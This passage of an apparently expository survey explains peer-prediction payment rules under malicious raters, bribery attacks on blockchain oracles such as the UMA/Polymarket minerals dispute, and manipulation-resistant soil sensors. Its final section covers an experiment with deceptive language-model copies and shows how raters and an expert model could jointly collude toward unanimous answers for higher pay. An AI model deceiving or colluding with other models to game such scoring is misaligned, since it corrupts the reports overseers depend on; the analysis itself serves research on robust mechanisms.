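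Proofs are also an imperfect guide to how mechanisms perform. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulations of peer grading, stronger theoretical guarantees only loosely predicted resistance to strategic grading. They also describe an experiment by Goran Radanovic and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, in which students received extra credit for grading quizzes. Students rewarded under a related rule, which gives more credit for agreement when the shared answer is rare, graded more accurately than those rewarded under simpler schemes.

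## Crowds in which a fixed share of raters is malicious

Researchers usually assume that a fixed share of the crowd is malicious and may do anything, including collude. Malicious raters don't mind losing pay, so no payment rule will stop them from lying. The organiser has to work out whether the other raters still have a reason to be honest, and whether she can separate their good reports from the rest.

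### How malicious raters dilute honest pay

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task score, two honest raters in the h/l example average 0.178. Suppose a share γ of a large crowd always reports the opposite of what it sees. An honest rater agrees with one of these reversers about the same item with probability 1 − 0.733 = 0.267, and about two different items with probability 0.444. She therefore averages −0.178 with a reverser, losing exactly what she would gain with an honest peer. Her expected score is

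0.178 × (1 − γ) − 0.178 × γ = 0.178 × (1 − 2γ)

The score reaches zero when half the crowd is malicious. Beyond that point, a rater who wants money earns more by reversing her own reports too.

When less than half of the raters are malicious, the organiser can offset the dilution by paying more. If 30% of raters are reversers, honest pay falls to 0.071, and multiplying the payments by 2.5 restores it. If looking at an item takes effort that a rater values at 0.02, honest work is worthwhile until the malicious share reaches 44%. With payments ten times as high, this limit rises to 49%, but no multiple raises it above 50%.

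Malicious raters who always give the same answer do less harm than reversers under this score. An honest rater averages zero when paired with them, so her pay falls only to 0.178 × (1 − γ). They do more harm than reversers under the Brier payments, which are calculated one item at a time. A rater who has seen h should report it only if she thinks the reference report is more than 60% likely to be h. That probability is normally 80%, but it drops to 60% if a quarter of the crowd always reports l, and she then has no reason to be honest. Reversers would have to make up a third of the crowd to remove her incentive.

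### When malicious raters know more than honest ones

Malicious raters can also pool their signals, work out the truth and report its opposite. Suppose two thirds of the items in the h/l example are good, and honest raters see h on 88% of the good items and 25% of the bad ones. These rates reproduce the example's probabilities. An honest rater then averages a score of −0.281 when paired with one of these malicious raters, so her expected score reaches zero when only 39% of the crowd is malicious.

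Liu and Wei prove a general version of this limit in *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020). In federated learning, participants train AI models on their own data and share only the models. Liu and Wei treat each participant as a rater whose report is a classifier, a model that sorts examples into classes. The organiser runs the classifiers on unlabelled examples and scores their answers against each other with Correlated Agreement.

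Their Theorem 7 covers classifiers with two possible answers. Let J be 1 minus a classifier's two error rates, which are the share of positive examples it misses and the share of negative examples it wrongly marks as positive. A perfect classifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The proof has three steps:

1. If two classifiers make independent errors once the truth is given, a rater's expected score against a peer equals the peer's J times her expected score against the truth.
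2. A malicious classifier can have a negative J, but not below −J*, where J* belongs to the best possible classifier. Otherwise, reversing its answers would produce a classifier better than the best one.
3. Honesty therefore remains the best reply if the honest peers outweigh the worst malicious ones, so that (1 − γ) × J is greater than γ × J*.

Liu and Wei write the condition as

(1 − γ) / γ > J* / J

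If honest participants' classifiers are as good as the best possible one, the mechanism tolerates any malicious share below half. The limit falls as honest participants' classifiers get worse. If they misclassify 40% of each class and the malicious participants know the truth, the limit is 17%.

The assumption of independent errors matters because malicious participants may be able to predict an honest classifier's mistakes. Suppose the two classes are equally common and honest classifiers are right 80% of the time on each. The theorem then allows a malicious share of up to 37.5%. But if the malicious participants obtain one rater's classifier and submit the opposite of its labels, she scores −0.5 with each of them and 0.18 with each honest peer. A malicious share of about 26% is enough to reduce her expected score to zero.

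Liu and Wei also ran an experiment meant to represent a malicious share of 30%. They scored image classifiers against a peer's answers, giving 70% weight to its answers to the original images and 30% to its answers to images altered to fool it. Scores fell as a classifier misreported more often, though less steadily with photographs than with handwritten digits.

This test was easier than one using a crowd with 30% malicious raters. The researchers mixed the peer's probabilities for the original and altered images before choosing an answer, so the altered image could not change any answer to which the peer gave more than about a 71% probability on the original.

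### Payments that withstand corrupted comparisons

Theorem 7 leaves open whether raters could earn more in another equilibrium. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (2021), Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang wanted honesty to pay at least as well as the alternatives, whatever the malicious raters do. In their model, a single adversary controls all the malicious accounts and sees their signals before choosing their reports. The other raters are self-interested and will also lie if it pays.

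The payment measures how strongly a rater's reports depend on a peer's. It takes Δ, the difference from chance that Correlated Agreement uses, for each pair of possible reports x and y, and adds up the sizes regardless of sign:

½ Σ |Δ(x, y)|

This quantity is a form of mutual information, so a rater who changes or ignores their signal can only reduce it. For two honest raters in the h/l example, it is again 0.178.

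The simplest version compares each rater with one randomly chosen peer. A malicious peer can distort the result by up to 1, so the guarantee weakens as the malicious share γ grows. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that honesty is the best choice to within about 4γ, plus an error that shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. In the h/l example, this guarantee is useful only if 4γ is less than 0.178, so fewer than 4.4% of raters can be malicious.

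The second version combines many peers. To score Ann, the organiser divides the items among her peers and collects a batch of paired reports for each. With 101 raters and 10,000 items, each of Ann's 100 peers has 100 pairs. If Ann and a peer are honest, they both say h in about 53% of their pairs, and chance typically moves this by about five percentage points.

Suppose 10 of the 100 peers are malicious and want to shift the overall figure by three points. Each of their batches would have to be off by 30 points, or six times the usual variation, and would stand out. A malicious rater can avoid detection only by staying close to what an honest one might report. Having each peer rate more items reduces the usual variation, which makes smaller distortions easier to detect.

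The organiser therefore estimates the probability of each pair of reports with an algorithm designed to handle some corrupted batches, then computes Ann's payment from the estimate. The algorithm's error is proportional to γ/√K, where K is the number of items per peer, so it approaches zero as K grows.

Schoenebeck and colleagues take this algorithm from *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant. Its proof covers a malicious share of only up to 1 in 900. The theorem also requires a very large crowd, since one term in its formula for the number of raters is more than 900² = 810,000, before an unspecified constant. Each rater must also report on at least as many items as she has peers, although the organiser can reduce the number of items required by scoring only a random sample of raters and paying the others nothing.

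A better algorithm can replace the original without changes to the rest of the mechanism. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives one that works for any malicious share below half, with explicit error bounds for shares up to 40%. In simulations with malicious shares up to 49%, it did almost as well as a method that was given the list of corrupt batches.

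The proven bounds are much less practical. With 10% malicious raters and two possible signals, keeping the total error in the estimated probabilities below 0.05 would take roughly 90,000 items per peer.

The mechanism also assumes that every pair of raters is related in the same way. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that could relax this assumption. It allows honest batches to differ slightly, with error that grows in proportion to the difference. It also limits how much the result reveals about any one person's batch. But the proof covers only a small malicious share, so it doesn't improve on Jain and Orlitsky's 40%.

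Another limitation is that the guarantee compares honesty only with plans in which all self-interested raters follow the same strategy. Schoenebeck and colleagues cannot rule out an equilibrium in which some of them follow a different strategy and earn more.

Another version recovers the answers for items that have a true label. The organiser splits the raters into three groups. She uses the first to estimate how often raters make each kind of error and the second to infer the labels, then pays members of the third according to how strongly their reports depend on those labels. The groups then swap roles. This version tolerates at most a third of the malicious share that the batch algorithm can handle, or 1 in 2,700 raters with the original algorithm.

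### Why a malicious majority can imitate an honest crowd

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the organiser cannot determine from the reports alone whom to believe. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove this with an imitation argument in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*.

Suppose a third of the raters are reliable and rate 30 essays, of which essays 1 to 10 are the best. Another third shuffles the essay numbers and rates the essays exactly as reliable raters would if essays 11 to 20 were the best. The last third does the same for essays 21 to 30. All three groups have the same level of internal agreement, equally plausible mistakes and the same natural variation.

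An organiser who sees only the ratings has three equally convincing accounts of which essays are good. More raters or a better algorithm won't make one account more convincing than the others. Payments won't help either, because a rule that treats all raters alike and all essays alike pays all three groups the same. An honest majority prevents this, because the malicious raters are then too few to form an equally large group that imitates the honest one.

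The organiser can identify the reliable group by rating some of the essays herself. If a share α of raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. With α = 1/3, she has at most three candidates, and a modest number of her own ratings can show which one agrees with her. The previous section used trusted ratings like these to set payments instead.

### Recovering good items from a reliable minority

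Steinhardt and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that finds roughly the best share β of the items. Reliable raters must make independent errors and broadly agree with the requester about which items are better. They may be harsher or more lenient than she is and may often be wrong. With good-or-bad ratings, each one needs to match her view only 60% of the time. The other raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

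The procedure has five steps:

1. The requester gives each rater a random selection of items and enters the ratings in a table with one row per rater. Most cells stay empty, and the algorithm treats them as zeros.
2. She then rates a random selection herself. By waiting until the others have finished, she prevents them from adapting to her ratings.
3. An algorithm estimates each rater's list of top items, including items that the rater never saw. It looks for lists that fit the submitted ratings while requiring that a small number of patterns explain most of the table.
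4. The requester scores every list against her own ratings, keeps the best share α of the lists and averages them.
5. She turns the average into a definite set of items by a random draw. If the set does poorly on a second sample of her ratings, she draws again.

Step 3 is necessary because two raters in a large crowd will rarely have rated the same item, so the organiser cannot compare them directly and has to find groups from the whole table. Reliable raters share nearly the same list, so they form one of the few patterns. The limit on patterns is technically a cap on the table's nuclear norm, a number that tends to be small when a few patterns account for all the rows. The cap must allow 1/α patterns, because the malicious raters can create that many imitation crowds.

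Each list also has a fixed maximum length. Without this limit, a spammer could give top marks to half the items and gain more influence than an honest rater who praises only one in ten.

With at least 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. When there are as many items as raters, the work required is of the order of

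ratings per rater: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the requester: log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the requester doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, but both numbers can be large. Suppose a quarter of the raters are reliable, and the requester wants the top tenth of the items with an error of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, the formulas give 6.4 million ratings per rater and about 6,000 by the requester. Halving the reliable share would multiply the number of ratings per rater by eight.

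Steinhardt and colleagues think the first figure is probably much higher than necessary. The formula they hope is achievable would give about 1,400. The requester's share of the work is already close to the minimum when reliable raters are no more common than good items.

Later methods need less from each rater in simpler settings. Meister (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considers items that each have one of two possible values, where the organiser knows the values of a fixed number of items. If each rater judges r items and reliable raters err with probability p, the method can recover almost all the values when the share of reliable raters exceeds 1/(2 − 2p)^r. With ten items per rater and a 10% error rate, a share of 0.3% is enough. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to training a classifier when 80% of the workers are malicious, again with a fixed number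 of trusted answers.

### Coalitions that want both money and influence

These methods make different assumptions about the raters who are not malicious, and they protect different things:

| Method | Malicious share allowed | Other raters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlated Agreement** | Up to half, or less if malicious raters are better informed | Self-interested, with independent errors | Honesty is a rater's best reply to honest peers |
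| **Robust mutual information** | 1 in 900, or up to 40% with the newer algorithm | Self-interested and all related in the same way | Honesty is close to the best reply and the best-paid common strategy |
| **Recovery with the requester's own ratings** | Even a large majority, at a rising cost | A reliable share who need no incentive | The chosen items are nearly as good as the best ones |

A coalition may want to push a false answer and also get paid for it. The first two methods allow for such a coalition, since the malicious raters can have any motive. They protect the incentives of everyone else but do not limit what the coalition earns.

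Under Correlated Agreement, coalition members who report the opposite of their signals lose money. They can earn more by reporting the hash labels from the previous section. Once the coalition exceeds about 36% of raters, this strategy pays members more than raters earn in an honest crowd.

The robust payment stops this plan when the coalition is small enough. A member agrees perfectly with fellow colluders in only a minority of her batches, so the algorithm treats those batches as corrupt. In her remaining batches, the label is unrelated to honest reports, so she earns almost nothing.

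But the same payment rewards reversed reports, because mutual information measures how strongly two sets of reports depend on each other, not the direction of the dependence. A rater who reverses every signal earns the same 0.178 as an honest one. A coalition that works out the truth and reports its opposite earns 0.281 per member, 58% more than honest raters.

An organiser who knows that honest signals agree more often than they would by chance could instead apply Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to the robust estimate. The reversed truth would then earn −0.281. Schoenebeck and colleagues analyse only the version that ignores direction, and they leave detecting and punishing malicious raters to future work.

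Steinhardt and colleagues limit raters' influence directly and don't use payments. If the requester pays everyone a flat fee, a coalition gains no money by lying and can do only limited damage to the selection. But any rater can collect the fee without doing any work, so the method works only if enough people will rate carefully without a financial reason.

### Attacks on working rating systems

Simulations show the one-half barrier. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents rate one another after completing tasks. In one simulated attack, dishonest agents gave honest ones a score of zero. The system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while the attackers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all of them once the attackers approached half of all agents.

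Some systems fail with a much smaller share of malicious raters. On the social network X, users rate Community Notes, short corrections attached to posts, and an algorithm decides which notes to publish. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated this algorithm with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Malicious raters could suppress helpful notes once they made up between 5% and 19% of the crowd, and get bad notes published once they made up between 7% and 20%, depending on how polarised and biased the ordinary raters were. Even when ordinary raters were unpolarised and ignored their biases, 20% was enough to do both.

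*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports better results for statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability. When the researchers corrupted the labels of up to half the annotators in an image dataset, the models' advantage over a simple majority vote grew with the number of bad annotators. But these annotators chose their labels independently at random, which is much easier to withstand than a coordinated false answer.

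For numerical forecasts, a simple defence is to discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) proves that this is the best possible rule in its basic setting when the organiser measures errors by their absolute size. The worst-case loss depends on the share of experts who are malicious, not on the total number of experts.

An attacker that can change what raters see may not need to control any of them. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) considers a case where the party under evaluation manipulates the evidence before anyone reports on it. Even if all the raters are honest, they can then agree on a false answer.

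*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* proves that an organiser who sees only the reports can identify such manipulation exactly when the sensors are diverse. The paper tests this on 37,280 measurements of European soil, using eight models that estimate carbon content. When soil moisture was changed in simulation, methods that ignored possible manipulation overstated the carbon credit by up to 57%. A method that estimated carbon and manipulation together was about seven times less sensitive to these changes, but it made larger errors when nobody had tampered with the soil.

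## Bribery and vote buying in blockchain oracles

A program on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out automatically, but it can't observe who won an election. An oracle supplies such facts. In some oracles, the owners of a digital token vote on the answer, and those who voted with the majority receive a reward. This is peer prediction on a single item, with the majority's answer as the reference report. A false answer can move millions of dollars from one group of bettors to another, so the stakes are much higher than in a grading exercise.

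### Paying voters to match the majority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the basic design under the name SchellingCoin. *Accord* (2026) gives its payment rule. Each holder votes in secret, and a holder with h tokens then receives

+δ × h for voting with the majority

−δ × h for voting against it

where δ is a fixed rate. At a rate of 1%, someone with 1,000 tokens gains or loses 10. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing the answer they expect others to choose. SchellingCoin relies on the truth being that answer.

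When voters are paid for agreeing, a unanimous false answer is as stable as a unanimous true one, and voters may drift towards a false one without colluding. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider raters whose impressions of an item vary continuously around zero. If the organiser asks them to say "high" when their impression is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise, a rater with an impression of 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that another rater is above 0.1, so she expects to earn more by saying "low". When raters like her switch, the effective cut-off rises, which gives those just above the new cut-off the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low" about every item.

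### A bribe that costs nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how a briber can push an oracle's voters to a false answer, and credits Andrew Miller with the idea. Suppose 101 voters decide whether an event happened, and it did not. The oracle pays $10 to everyone in the majority and nothing to the others. A briber promises each person who votes yes $11 if yes loses and nothing if yes wins.

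| | Most others vote no | Most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote no (true)** | $10 | $0 |
| **Vote yes (false), no bribe** | $0 | $10 |
| **Vote yes (false), with the bribe** | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe, voting yes pays more however most of the others vote. A voter who is 95% sure that the truth will win expects $9.50 from voting no and $10.95 from voting yes. If everyone follows this reasoning, yes wins, the oracle pays each voter the usual $10, and the briber owes nothing. The attack is named after the promised payment, where P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount.

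Voters have to believe that the briber would pay. The briber can convince them by locking the money in a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out automatically under fixed conditions. At most 50 of the 101 voters can lose, so locking up $550 is enough. The briber gets it back if the attack succeeds.

The voters don't need to meet, trust each other or share any money. Each voter can expect the attack to fail and still do best by joining it. Han and Tao's threshold of 28 colluders out of 100 offers no protection against this attack, because it is based only on the mechanism's own payments.

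The attack also works on the Brier payments in the h/l example. When the reference report is l, a rater gets −0.28 for saying h and 0.68 for saying l, a difference of 0.96. If a briber promises slightly more than 0.96 to anyone who says h when the reference report is l, saying h becomes the better choice whatever the reference report is. Once everyone says h, no reference report is l, so the briber again pays nothing.

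The attack fails if most voters tell the truth regardless of the money. If 51 of the 101 voters do so, "no" wins, and the briber owes $11 to everyone who voted "yes".

### Deposits, appeals and counter-coordination

Buterin discusses three defences. The simplest, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, is to make voters put down a large deposit. The closer the vote, the more of their deposits the losers forfeit, and in an almost even vote they lose everything. If the deposit is $1,000, someone who votes yes and loses a close vote gives up the deposit as well as the $10 reward, so the briber has to promise more than $1,010. To promise $1,011 to as many as 50 losers, the briber must lock up $50,550 instead of $550. This stops bribers who can't raise the money, but a successful one still gets all of it back.

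Another defence is a form of appeal, in which each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the round before. Voters who help a false answer win can lose their reward in the next round, so the briber has to control the later rounds too. But a briber who openly promises to pay for one distant round, whatever its result, gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate. The promise doesn't have to extend forever either, because people care less about money far in the future. Buterin concludes that a large deposit gives about the same protection more simply.

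Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 60 of them vote no and 41 vote yes, the truth wins, and the group collects $600 from the oracle and $451 from the briber, which is $41 more than an honest crowd would earn. But each yes voter gets $11 and each no voter gets $10, so each of the 60 prefers to switch. Once ten have switched, yes wins and the briber pays nothing. Choosing votes with a weighted coin doesn't help, because a voter does best by always choosing yes if it pays more than no.

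A follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), describes a more general problem: systems that withstand attackers up to a certain size can still be exploited by larger ones. The post doesn't conclude that majority voting must fail in practice. Bitcoin's method of agreeing on its transaction history has the same weakness, since an attacker could promise miners slightly more than their normal reward for backing a losing version. It has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are honest to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

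### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket, a betting site where users trade on yes-or-no questions, settles many of them through an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it. A first challenge can restart the question, and a later one can send it to a vote by holders of the UMA token. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the holders vote in secret, reveal their votes afterwards and decide within two to four days. The more tokens a holder has staked, the more their vote counts. An answer needs 65% of the vote, and holders who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

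Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%.

One of these disputes concerned a market with about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the market's probability of a yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had no agreement. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, use the case as their main example of a failed settlement. One user proposed yes prematurely, another challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters accepted it anyway. They could have answered "too early", which was the final decision in 54% of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected.

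Many users blamed a "whale", meaning someone who owns a large number of tokens. Accounts of the whale's voting power differ:

- The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog passed on a claim by the journalist Colin Wu, who cited a statement on Discord. Wu wrote that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes.
- CoinDesk's article *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) named an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held more than 1.3 million tokens and was among the largest holders. It accused this account of manipulating the outcome, but found that the market's biggest winner had made only about $55,000.

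Neither figure is enough to decide a vote alone. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the total, voters cast about 20 million and yes needed 13 million to win, so at least 8 million must have come from other voters. It is unclear from the news reports whether those voters believed the answer, had bets of their own or wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders backing a false answer. UMA's secret ballot should make it harder to see how large holders vote, but holders discuss disputes on Discord before they vote. None of the news reports mentions a bribe like the one Buterin described.

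Polymarket told users that the alleged attack was "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). It acknowledged that the market had settled too soon and against users' expectations, but denied that this was a market failure, which would have justified refunds. It kept using UMA's voting process.

UMA's leaders have rejected similar accusations since then. When bettors contested another market later in 2025, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said in 2026 that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money.

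### Who votes, and what they stand to lose

In October 2025, *SoK* reported that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to settle any dispute. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated.

Voters can also bet on the questions they decide. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. A former member of a committee that votes on behalf of other token holders admitted that he routinely bet on disputed questions while voting on them. He argued that people without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research. The committee had dismissed him over allegations of earlier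 market manipulation, which he denied.

Lambur argues that token holders have a strong reason to vote honestly, because their tokens would become worthless if UMA were manipulated. This deters small holders less. Newman (2023) argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that each Bitcoin-style miner barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and that other people bear most of the damage. Likewise, a voter with 0.1% of UMA's tokens bears a thousandth of any fall in their value, and her vote probably won't change whether they fall. A lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

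Liu and colleagues compared the possible gain from a false result with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They measured the gain by the total value of open bets, which is an upper limit, since an attacker is unlikely to own every winning position. The possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens in 24 of the 3,029 disputed markets with usable data. The value of the tokens can also overstate the cost of an attack, because an attacker who wins a UMA vote keeps the stake and pays no penalty, while the honest minority is penalised.

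One proposal adds a second stage of review. If a false result could earn an attacker $650,000, the vote would go ahead only with at least $1 million staked on it, so that controlling 65% of the vote would put at least $650,000 at risk. The stakes would stay locked after the vote while anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer. The original payout would stand, but the reviewer could confiscate the stakes behind a false answer and compensate the users who lost money.

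This would also make the P + epsilon attack expensive. Voters who helped a false answer win would still lose their stakes, so the briber would have to compensate them whether the attack succeeded or failed. The review acts as a kind of spot check, and its protection depends on somebody appealing and the reviewer being right. It doesn't resolve disputes about unclear wording, such as whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's outfit counted as a suit, because there may be no single true answer.

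### What changed by the end of 2026

After the minerals dispute, Polymarket asked its users for suggestions and promised clearer rules. In March 2026, its founder, Shayne Coplan, still called the process "messy" and was still promising improvements.

Nechepurenko describes a newer version of UMA's oracle that can allow only approved accounts to propose answers, although he warns that the documentation doesn't establish when Polymarket enforced this. Fewer premature proposals would mean fewer disputes like the minerals one, but a large token holder could still swing the vote once a dispute begins.

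In October 2026, Polymarket began testing software that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. Automatic data feeds settle questions such as a cryptocurrency's price without a vote, but many political questions still need someone to interpret the evidence.

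Polymarket has also overruled UMA on rare occasions. In one case, almost all token holders voted that Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, and Polymarket declared them wrong, according to CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page. The power to overrule votes gives users some protection against a corrupt vote, but it makes Polymarket the final judge.

Users continue to challenge proposed settlements under the existing process. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that users had challenged two proposals to settle a market as "yes", which sent the market to a final review.

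### Soil sensors that respond differently

Other oracles report physical measurements, and the owner of the site may be able to change what the instruments measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, by Junhao Song and colleagues, studies payments to landowners for carbon stored in their soil. Drying the soil before a measurement raises the carbon estimates of seven of the eight AI models that serve as sensors.

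The researchers describe each reading as

reading = θ + α × s + noise

where θ is the true carbon content, s is the strength of the manipulation, and α is how strongly that sensor responds to it.

Suppose the soil contains 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, and the owner applies a manipulation of strength 5. Ignoring noise, a sensor with an α of 1 reads 25, and one with an α of 0.2 reads 21. The gap of 4 must equal 0.8 times the strength, so the organiser can work out that the strength is 5 and the true carbon content is 20. If both sensors had an α of 1, both would read 25, and no calculation based on the readings could distinguish this site from an unmanipulated one with 25 grams per kilogram.

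The sensor diversity condition therefore requires that the values of α not all be equal, so a set of sensors made of copies of one AI model would fail it. Song and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for deterring the owner, among payment rules that use only the reports and never pay an honest owner less for having more carbon. If the owner can manipulate the soil in several ways, the sensors must differ in their responses to each.

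A reporter runs each model and states an estimate and its uncertainty. The oracle scores the two together as a forecast of the other reporters' readings. If the uncertainties are fixed, the score depends only on the differences between estimates.

This is why the penalty for a coordinated shift shrinks as the coalition grows and vanishes only when all eight reporters join. The organiser's estimate of s doesn't change then either, so full collusion recreates the case of identical sensors. The penalty deters a partial coalition only if it exceeds what the landowner can pay the members, and there is no fixed coalition size at which protection suddenly ends.

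Even without collusion, manipulation is hard to detect on a single site. The estimate of its strength, s, is typically off by about 18 grams per kilogram, almost as much as the median carbon content of 19.9. A test that wrongly accuses 5% of honest owners catches only 7.7% of owners who manipulate with a strength of 20% of the true carbon content, and 29.4% of those who manipulate with a strength equal to the full content.

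One way the organiser can respond is to pay for the corrected estimate of θ, which removes the gain from manipulation. But this estimate has an average error of 57% on honest sites, compared with 24% for an ordinary weighted average.

The other option is to pay for the more accurate average and require the owner to put down a deposit, which they lose if the test flags manipulation. On a typical one-hectare site, the 20% manipulation earns an extra $483. Since the test flags cheats only 2.7 percentage points more often than honest owners, the deposit has to be about $17,800, more than four times the $4,269 that an honest owner earns.

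The measured differences between sensors are also less certain than the theorem requires. The researchers simulated the effect of moisture because no open dataset measured the same soil both wet and dry. The sensor with by far the lowest α, 0.004, was also the worst at predicting carbon, so it may respond weakly to moisture partly because it responds weakly in general. Without that sensor, the test catches 23% of the strongest manipulations instead of 29%.

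The formal guarantee assumes that reporters do not collude, so Song and colleagues recommend sealed reports and identity checks that stop one party from controlling every sensor through sybil accounts. Neither measure prevents a landowner from paying eight separate reporters to add the same amount.

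## An experiment with honest and deceptive copies of one language model

Most of the payment rules described so far deal with short reports, such as a vote or a grade. Language models write whole paragraphs, and two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Qiu and colleagues adapted a rule by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu to such answers, then tested it on groups of copies of one model, varying how many were told to deceive.

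### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

The method uses a separate language model, called the expert, which makes predictions and doesn't answer the question itself. To score Alice's answer against Bob's, the organiser takes three steps:

1. The expert reads the question and assigns a probability to the exact text that Bob wrote.
2. The expert reads the question again, this time with Alice's answer, and assigns a new probability to Bob's text.
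3. Alice earns the gain in log-probability:

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, she earns log 2, or 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, she loses the same amount. The probability of any particular 300-word answer is tiny, but a language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so the organiser adds up the logarithms and compares the two totals.

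The organiser repeats this for every pair of raters. The expert never has to judge whether an answer is right. Before each prediction, it also sees three earlier questions with both raters' answers, so it can learn something about their habits.

In the h/l example, an expert that knows the common prior and takes reports at face value would produce these payments:

| | Bob says h | Bob says l |
|---|---|---|
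| **Alice says h** | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| **Alice says l** | −0.51 | 0.59 |

The top left entry is log(0.8 / 0.667), because a report of h raises the chance that Bob says h from 67% to 80%. If everyone is honest, the average payment is 0.079. A rater who has seen l expects a payment of 0.15 for reporting l and −0.23 for reporting h.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 assumes that the raters and experts have a common prior and that the experts get higher rewards for better predictions. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any rater a higher reward.

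The proof has two parts. First, if everyone else is honest, distorting an answer cannot improve the expert's predictions on average. Second, in any equilibrium, Alice's expected payment from Bob is the mutual information between their answers, which neither can increase by distorting their own answer.

The second part works only if the expert adapts to the crowd. If everybody always says l, an expert that still treats reports as honest pays each of them 0.59, more than seven times the honest payment. An expert that has learned this pattern predicts l with certainty before seeing Alice's answer, so she earns nothing. Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts, so an expert could learn about the crowd only from the three earlier questions.

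An expert that adapts can also protect liars. If all the raters reverse their signals and the expert knows it, each rater earns 0.079, the same as an honest rater, and the theorem allows such ties.

Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover one rater deceiving alone, not collusion. A second theorem drops the common prior but requires a large and diverse pool of raters and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, and neither the link between two raters' answers nor the differences in people's beliefs can change a probability by more than a factor of 2.7. The theorem's formula then requires about 1,500 raters and as many experts to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The test with deceptive copies used four raters and one expert at a time.

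In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Qiu and colleagues ask whether Alice, Bob and the expert could all collude. They suggest a large, diverse pool of participants that might include people, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

The h/l example shows why the expert might take part. The expert's payment is the sum of the two log-probabilities, which averages −1.19 with an honest crowd and rises to zero if everyone gives the same answer and the expert expects it. That outcome is also an equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues state Theorem 1 for both experts and raters, but they prove only for raters that honesty earns the highest payment, and in this example it does not do so for the expert. With four raters, moving from honesty to unanimity would raise the expert's payment by 1.19 per comparison and lower the raters' total by about 0.31. A developer who trained all five models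 on their combined payment would therefore reward unanimity.

### One, two or three deceivers out of four

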